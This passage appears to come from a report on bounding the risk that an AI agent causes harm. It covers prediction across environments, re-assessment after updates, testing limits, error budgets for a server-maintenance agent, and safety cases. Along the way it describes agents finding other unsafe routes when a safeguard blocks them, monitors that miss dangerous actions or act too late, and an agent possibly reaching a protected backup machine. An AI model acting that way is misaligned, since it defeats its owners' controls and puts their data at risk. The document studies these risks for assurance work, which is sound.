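Elicitation cannot show how often the agent will cause harm in ordinary use. Extra training changes the agent, so if the retrained version wipes the disk in 60% of runs, the deployed version may do so far less often. It makes sense to keep two capability models, one of the deployed agent to estimate accidents and one of the agent after elicitation to estimate what a determined attacker could make it do.

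### Predicting an agent in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how far someone who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its decisions in another, assuming the agent isn't hiding anything. The agent is idealised. It has an internal model of cause and effect and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The paper calls the agent grounded if its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows those decisions and results but cannot see the model.

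One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among the patients observed so far, 40% had a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of those patients and B for half of them. The AI must now treat people who take another drug that gives everyone that level of blood pressure. It could choose either treatment, even though A seems the obvious choice, because nobody has observed how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. One internal model that fits all the data predicts success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, while another predicts 40% for A and 80% for B.

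Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after a known change like this one. In the simplest case, where the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out B if

p_A · u_A > p_B · u_B + (1 − p_B)

Here p_A is the share of observed cases with treatment A in which the new condition already held, and u_A is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms for B are defined the same way. The left side is the lowest possible average utility for A, which assumes zero utility in every case the data do not cover. The right side is the highest possible average utility for B, which assumes a utility of 1 in every case the data do not cover.

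If the new condition was equally common with both treatments (p_A = p_B = p), the requirement becomes u_A − u_B > (1 − p)/p. When p is 95%, a difference of 5.3 percentage points in average utility is enough. When p is 50% or less, the difference would have to exceed 100 points, so the observer cannot rule anything out.

In a safety test, the new condition might be that the server is real. If that held in none of the observed runs, then p = 0, and the theorem does not allow the observer to rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues show in another theorem that data from several environments can narrow the range, which is a reason to vary the simulator deliberately. An assessor who can't use a real server can still vary the signs that might lead an agent to recognise one, such as real-looking customer records.

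Predictions are even weaker when nobody can specify the change. If the agent learns only that something about a variable will be different, no amount of earlier data can rule out any decision. Some knowledge of the new environment helps, but may not be enough to rule one out. In one version of the medical example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the relevant blood pressure, up from 40%, and the general bound still excludes neither treatment.

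The idealised agent is in some ways easier to predict than a real one, whose internal model may be slightly wrong. In the original example, the observer can be sure only that A's expected success rate is at most 40 points below B's. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, this limit rises to 55 points. If the agent pursues a goal with no known connection to the result the observer measures, the observer cannot rule anything out from the data.

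But the theorems allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange. Someone who knows how the agent was built, or which variables can influence one another, could rule out many of these models. The theorems limit what an observer can prove from behaviour alone. A reasonable guess that the agent will behave as before may still be right most of the time.

### Changes after the assessment

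A capability model describes one version of the agent. An update, a new tool or notes kept from earlier jobs can change the agent's behaviour, so a clean test record from the old version does not bound the new version's probability of harm. Repeating the whole assessment after each change would be slow. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, a method that uses a few observations of the changed agent to find which parts of the old model need new queries.

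One example is a rover that used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it collects them only when the battery is full. Mission planners still using the old model would plan trips on which the rover collects too few samples.

DAAISy starts from the old model and a short recording of the new agent. Like the agent interrogation algorithm, it treats each predicate's place in an action's precondition or effect as a slot. It checks the states before and after each recorded action against the old model. For example, if the agent performs an action while a predicate that the old model requires is false, that requirement must be wrong. DAAISy marks the slots in question as unknown, then uses queries to choose between the three possibilities for each.

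Lost abilities are harder to find, because a recording shows only what an agent did. DAAISy looks for detours by using the old model to calculate the shortest route between the start and end of a recorded route. If the agent took a longer route, it has presumably lost an ability, and DAAISy marks the slots of the action at which the two routes first diverge.

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six standard planning problems, using one recording of ten actions for each. The table shows the average number of queries that DAAISy and the agent interrogation algorithm, which starts from scratch, each needed to reach the same accuracy when half the slots had changed.

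| Planning problem | Slots in the model | Starting from scratch | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy needed between 19% and 43% as many queries as the interrogation algorithm to reach the same accuracy, and it needed more queries when more had changed. However, that accuracy was below 100%. When more than half the slots had changed, DAAISy got at least 70% of them right in five of the six problems. The interrogation algorithm gets all of them right if it runs to the end.

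The errors arise because DAAISy re-examines a slot only when an observation suggests that it may have changed. Suppose an update makes the server agent delete any backup more than a week old. If the recording shows the agent working only with last night's backup, nothing in it contradicts the old model, and DAAISy misses the new danger. An assessor should therefore retest the capabilities that matter most for safety after every update, whatever the recordings show.

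The search for lost abilities also requires an agent that always takes the shortest route, and language-model agents often don't. The grid agent that Bramblett and colleagues tested picked up keys it did not need. A detour by such an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has lost an ability. This matters for safety when the lost ability was a safeguard, such as restoring a database from its backup.

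DAAISy works only for deterministic agents in fully observable environments, and support for agents with random outcomes is left to future work. For a deterministic agent, one observation can show that the old model is wrong. But if an update doubles the rate at which the server agent deletes backups, from 8% to 16%, no single run contradicts the old model, because the possible outcomes are the same as before. Even an assessor who knows the old rate exactly needs roughly 100 runs for a three-in-four chance of noticing the change, and roughly 8,000 for the same chance of noticing a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

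New outcomes are easier to detect. If the deployed agent produces a transition that has zero probability in the capability model, either the agent has changed or the model was incomplete, and either way the assessor should retest that capability. A monitor such as ProbGuard, which already translates the agent's steps into abstract states, could record these transitions while the agent works.

DAAISy handles new actions by adding them to the old model with empty preconditions and effects, but it requires the predicates to stay the same. This is a problem when a new tool makes a new kind of harm possible. For example, if an update lets the server agent copy databases to outside storage, the existing predicates can't describe a leak of customer records. The assessor has to add a predicate for the leak and then test every capability that might use the tool.

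## What bound would be low enough to justify deployment

Suppose the assessor has run 2,995 episodes without harm, which puts the upper bound at 0.1% per episode, and has good reason to think the bound holds on the real server. The owner still can't decide whether to deploy the agent from that figure alone, because the decision also depends on how many episodes there will be, how serious the harm is, who makes the requests, and how the work would get done without the agent.

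### Exposure and severity

At a risk of 0.1% per episode, a company that runs 100 episodes a year can expect one accident in ten years. A hosting provider whose customers run a million episodes can expect 1,000. To expect at most one, the provider needs a risk of one in a million, and showing that at 95% confidence takes about 3 million clean runs. At that risk, there is still a 63% chance of at least one accident. Cutting that chance to 5% would require a risk of about one in 20 million, which would take 58 million clean runs to show.

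The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one system, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

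ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazardous event by severity and controllability as well as exposure (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). These ratings determine how rigorous the development and assurance must be. On the server, controllability would include the chance that an administrator notices a missing backup before anyone needs it.

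Sometimes a rough comparison of costs and savings is enough. If losing the database would cost a small shop $5,000, a 0.1% risk of losing it in each episode costs $5 per episode on average, which is worth paying if the agent saves an administrator half an hour. For a hospital that would lose $10 million, the same risk costs an average of $10,000 per episode.

The acceptable bound also depends on how often human administrators delete backups. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes a similar comparison for self-driving cars. In one of its scenarios, the cars go on sale when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver, improve until they are about 90% safer, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. But an agent can be riskier than human administrators with the same accident rate, because every copy of it has the same faults, while administrators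 make different mistakes on different days. If a new disk format confused the agent, thousands of owners could lose their data in one night.

### Average users and malicious users

Littlewood and Strigini warn that the reliability of the same program varies considerably from one user to another. In the model of the server agent, for example, the worst pair of requests causes an unrecoverable loss 0.4% of the time, and the worst sequence of ten does so 3.0% of the time. Suppose ordinary administrators make the dangerous pair of requests in 1% of episodes and face no risk in the rest. Their average risk is 0.004% per episode, while a malicious user with ten requests per episode can reach 3.0%, 750 times as high.

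If one episode in 10,000 comes from such a user, a million episodes will include about 40 accidental losses and 3 deliberate ones. For a harm of this size, the average over expected users is a reasonable basis for the deployment decision, if someone checks whether the mix of users changes.

If a single success would be intolerable, the assessor has to use the worst sequence rather than the average, include intents that no honest user would have, and test the agent after elicitation. A malicious user can choose the target and keep trying, and at 3.0% per episode, 100 episodes give a 95% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts also has to be limited, because a determined user will eventually succeed if the probability per attempt is fixed above zero.

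### Why testing runs out

Engineers knew long before language models that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system that should have only a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

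Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same point about self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for a clean record, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

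Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time *t* without failure, after running for time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours must either watch for a billion hours or begin with strong reasons to trust the system.

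Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Agents in simulators partly fit this exception, since the assessor can run many copies at once. At ten minutes per episode, 3 million episodes would take 57 years on one simulator but 21 days on 1,000.

A well-funded assessor could establish a bound of one in a million for the simulated agent. Extending that bound to the real agent would require checking the simulator to the same precision, which would take about 3 million real episodes, as many as testing the agent without the simulator.

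### What can stand in for more tests

The main reply to these calculations is that an assessor rarely starts from ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence can support. For example, before any road tests, engineers might be 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many prior distributions fit that statement, so the method calculates the result for the least favourable one.

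If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it is below a higher limit *p*, the number of clean miles needed is approximately

n = ln( 19 · (1 − θ)/θ ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With the human fatality rate as *p* and a hundredth of it as ε, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
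| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Justified prior confidence of 90% thus cuts the 275 million miles of testing by three-quarters. The last row shows the danger of relying on prior confidence. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the whole argument depends on where the 95% came from.

A record of earlier successes supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no prior knowledge and sees a development method succeed *n* times out of *n* should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying 90% confidence therefore takes eight similar products, all known to have met the same target. Few AI developers could name eight, and each product would have needed a long period of use to show that it met the target.

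Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of prior confidence is a safety subsystem simple enough for ordinary verification, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The server agent can then remain a black box, because an assessor who cannot inspect it may still be able to inspect a short program that blocks deletion of the last backup.

The assessor must also measure the drawbacks of safeguards. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customers' transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but if the server agent is blocked from deleting the backup, it might similarly overwrite the file with an empty one.

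Logs can also make a safeguard look safer than it is. A monitor can fail by blocking a harmless action or by allowing a dangerous one. In a hypothetical example, Salako and Muhammad count four failures in 50,000 decisions by a driving monitor, two of each kind. If the log recorded only the total, all four could have been dangerous actions that the monitor allowed. They show that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data even when they try to use it cautiously. It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

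Deployment itself provides evidence about safety if it starts small. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, as long as feedback from the road can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Traditional safety engineering, they say, assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough. Salako and Muhammad cite a related method, confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead.

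By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started from ignorance can be about 95% confident after 3,000 clean episodes that the next 150 will also be clean. If they are, the following stage can be slightly larger. However, the chance of going from 3,000 episodes to 3 million without any harm is still only 3,000/3,000,000, or 0.1%, however many stages there are. Staging does limit how many servers are running the agent when the first accident happens. This helps a lot if the owner can recover from one accident, but not at all if the first accident is a catastrophe.

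### How a bound enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use has to be stated because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes, no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The claim that an agent is safe is too vague to support, but evidence could support or refute the claim that it causes an unrecoverable loss in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes on servers with a backup from the previous night.

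*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument for advanced AI. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) develops the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the system could help cause serious harm, designs test tasks to represent them, specifies how to run the tests, and uses the results to argue that the risk is acceptable.

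A capability model could supply part of the evidence for each premise:

| Premise | Evidence from a capability model | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The list of routes to harm is complete enough | Sequences found by the hazard search | Harms that no predicate describes |
| The test tasks represent those routes | A test of each step, starting from the state the previous step leaves | Differences between the simulator and real use |
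| The tests drew out the agent's full ability | A separate model of the agent after elicitation, with refusals counted apart | Whether someone else could elicit more |
| The agent cannot complete any of the routes | An upper bound on its success at a necessary step | Whether a user could supply that step |

An assessor may need only one tight bound to support the last premise. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments, which test for a skill that experts consider necessary for severe harm. If a route has five necessary steps and the agent completes one of them in at most 0.1% of attempts, then the whole route succeeds in at most 0.1% of attempts, however good the agent is at the other four. But a user who can recognise a failed step and repeat it 1,000 times may have a 63% chance of completing it, and a user who already has the missing skill doesn't need the agent for that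 step.

The server agent's owner cannot make an inability argument, because the tests have shown the agent deleting backups and damaging data. The owner needs an argument about how rarely the agent does so, or about the controls around it.

### An error budget for the server agent

Suppose a company plans to use the agent for 100 episodes a year, each with up to ten uses of a capability. It can accept one unrecoverable loss in ten years, so its limit is a 0.1% chance of such a loss per episode. The assessor allows for three sources of error and splits the 5% error rate equally between the two bounds that come from test counts.

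| Source of error | Evidence | Allowance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of tests | 3,689 simulated episodes without a loss | 0.1% |
| Simulator | 3,689 real uses paired with simulated ones, without a mismatch | 1.0% |
| Abstraction | stale backups, which the model treats as usable | 0.3% |
| Total | | 1.4% |

The paired tests bound the mismatch rate at 0.1% per use, so the bound for ten uses is 1.0%. To set an allowance for the abstraction, the assessor learns from the company's records that 20% of episodes include a migration and that 30% of backups are stale. If the agent damages the data in 5% of migrations, the allowance is 20% × 30% × 5% = 0.3%. This allowance covers only the hidden difference the assessor knows about.

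The allowances can be added whether or not the errors are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to combine guarantees from separate safeguards. If three guarantees each hold with probability 99.9%, all three hold together with probability at least 99.7%.

The total is 14 times the company's limit. More simulation would barely help, because the simulator term would leave the bound at 1.3% even after an unlimited number of clean simulated episodes. The company would get a lower bound without the simulator. The 3,689 real uses make up about 369 episodes. If testers drew those episodes from the company's normal work, ran them on a spare machine, and checked after each one that the data was recoverable, a clean record would bound the risk at 0.8%, including the risk from stale backups.

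Refusing to migrate unless the backup is recent would remove the 0.3% but leave a total of 1.1%. Making the loss recoverable whatever the agent does would be a more effective restriction. The company could keep a nightly copy on a second machine that the agent can't access, and let the agent work only after a separate program has successfully restored that copy. A loss would then be unrecoverable only if the copy also failed.

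To show that the backup copy fails less than 0.1% of the time, the company needs 2,995 independent restores without a failure. One server makes one new copy a night, so collecting them from that server alone would take eight years. A provider that runs the same backup program on 100 servers could collect them in 30 nights, on real machines and without involving the agent. The bound would then hold even if the agent damaged the data in every episode.

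The safer claim is a risk of 0.1%, which already meets the company's limit. Multiplying that by the 1.4% would give about one in 70,000, but this assumes the two failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of the same program tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. A full disk might likewise both confuse the agent and spoil the nightly copy.

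Under this restriction, the company can lose up to a day's records, and it has to decide that such a loss is tolerable. The restriction also creates a new hazard: the agent could gain access to the second machine. The company can remove much of this risk by checking that the server holds no login details for that machine.

Some doubt about the assumptions remains, as it does for almost any reliability claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that a safety argument should treat such doubt formally. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the argument is sound and the risk is at most 0.1%, but has no idea of the risk if the argument is wrong. In the worst case, harm is certain if the argument is wrong, so the probability of harm in the next episode is 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%. Lowering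 the bound tenfold would only reduce this to about 5.0%. At that point, the company gains more from looking for flaws in the argument than from paying for further tests.

### How developers state their thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the safety frameworks used by developers of the largest AI models name capabilities, such as giving novices significant help with biological weapons, that would make the risk intolerable without sufficient safeguards. No major developer's framework appears to state its limit as a numerical probability of harm. Developers use tests and expert opinion to judge whether a model has one of the named capabilities. For a weaker model, a developer may only need to show that it performs worse than one already judged safe.

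Some policies set numerical thresholds for severity. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law does not put a number on the likelihood of such an incident. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material".

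*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how these frameworks would work in practice. It combines developers' frameworks, system cards (the safety reports published with new models), risk reports and laws into a description of a typical company that uses AI coding agents internally, and finds about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the description named someone with the authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody with the authority to scale it back. Real companies may well have such a person without saying so, but an outside assessor cannot count on a staged deployment being reversible without knowing who would reverse it.

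A developer can't directly compare a capability bound with its threshold. If an agent completes a necessary step in at most 2% of attempts, someone still has to decide whether 2% counts as significant help, for how many users and over how many attempts. Writing down the highest acceptable rate in advance would make it harder for the developer to adjust the standard after seeing the results.

### Whether to require quantitative guarantees

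Some researchers think powerful AI systems should have to come with numerical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a developer supply a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a probability. A capability model with a hazard formula and a bound is a similar but less ambitious approach that uses statistics instead of a proof.

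Bensalem and colleagues apply the idea to agents based on language models. They argue that testing alone cannot provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list all possible failures in advance. Their design has three safeguards, because different facts become available at different times. One would check the agent's plan for the server against the owner's instructions before the agent starts, another would check that the server is in a condition for which the agent was certified, and the last would watch the commands as they run. Each safeguard gives a probabilistic guarantee that the next one relies on. The design also limits how long the agent may work before a checkpoint.

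They acknowledge that important parts are missing. Nobody yet has a satisfactory way to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent, to keep the guarantees valid as conditions drift after deployment, or to extend them to several agents working together. Much the same difficulties limit a capability bound.

Others think that a structured argument in words is often the best available, and that a number would add false precision. Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons for this in the case of loss of control over AI. No established method breaks the possible routes to it into steps that an analyst could quantify, there have been no catastrophic cases from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply reliable figures. They apply methods from aviation and other industries that examine how people, software and procedures interact.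 They find that a valid control can fail because it acts too late. Developers' published materials mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent can do a great deal. A capability model of the agent alone would not reveal this problem, because the delay is in the monitoring.

The weakness of this approach is that different analysts would plausibly arrive at different sets of hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues say. The company with 100 episodes a year also needs to know whether to expect a loss every ten years or every ten months, and a qualitative case gives no clear answer. Even so, numbers may be useful in some cases and impractical in others, which is roughly the view of conventional software that Ashmore (2014) takes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that where developers can quantify reliability, they may miss chances to reduce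 risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require it.

The most sceptical position is that adequate models and specifications are out of reach. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will obtain strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world, and that the best available guarantees will cover only rough approximations over short periods. Proving that an AI system will not help cause an epidemic, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of human biology and behaviour than any that exists. Littlewood and Strigini had made a related point about software three decades earlier. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from the description.

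Supporters of guarantees can answer that many useful claims are narrow. The server's owner can define an unrecoverable loss, read the disk, and keep a backup out of the agent's reach without a model of the whole world. This seems right, and it suggests that the sceptics' argument is strongest for the harms that worry people most. Restoring a backup can't undo an epidemic, and the people who might cause one would choose their requests to defeat the tests.

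Data could help resolve part of the dispute. Researchers could publish a bound before each deployment and compare it with the accident rate afterwards. Accident rates that often exceeded the bounds would support the sceptics, while rates that stayed below them in fields more complicated than server maintenance would support requiring guarantees. Researchers could also check how many real incidents the assessor's predicates could describe, and whether separate teams analysing the same deployment found the same hazards. No published study appears to have made any of these checks for a learned capability model. For catastrophes, accident rates will never be available in time to inform the decision, so it has to rest on the other two checks and on how well the methods predict lesser harms.
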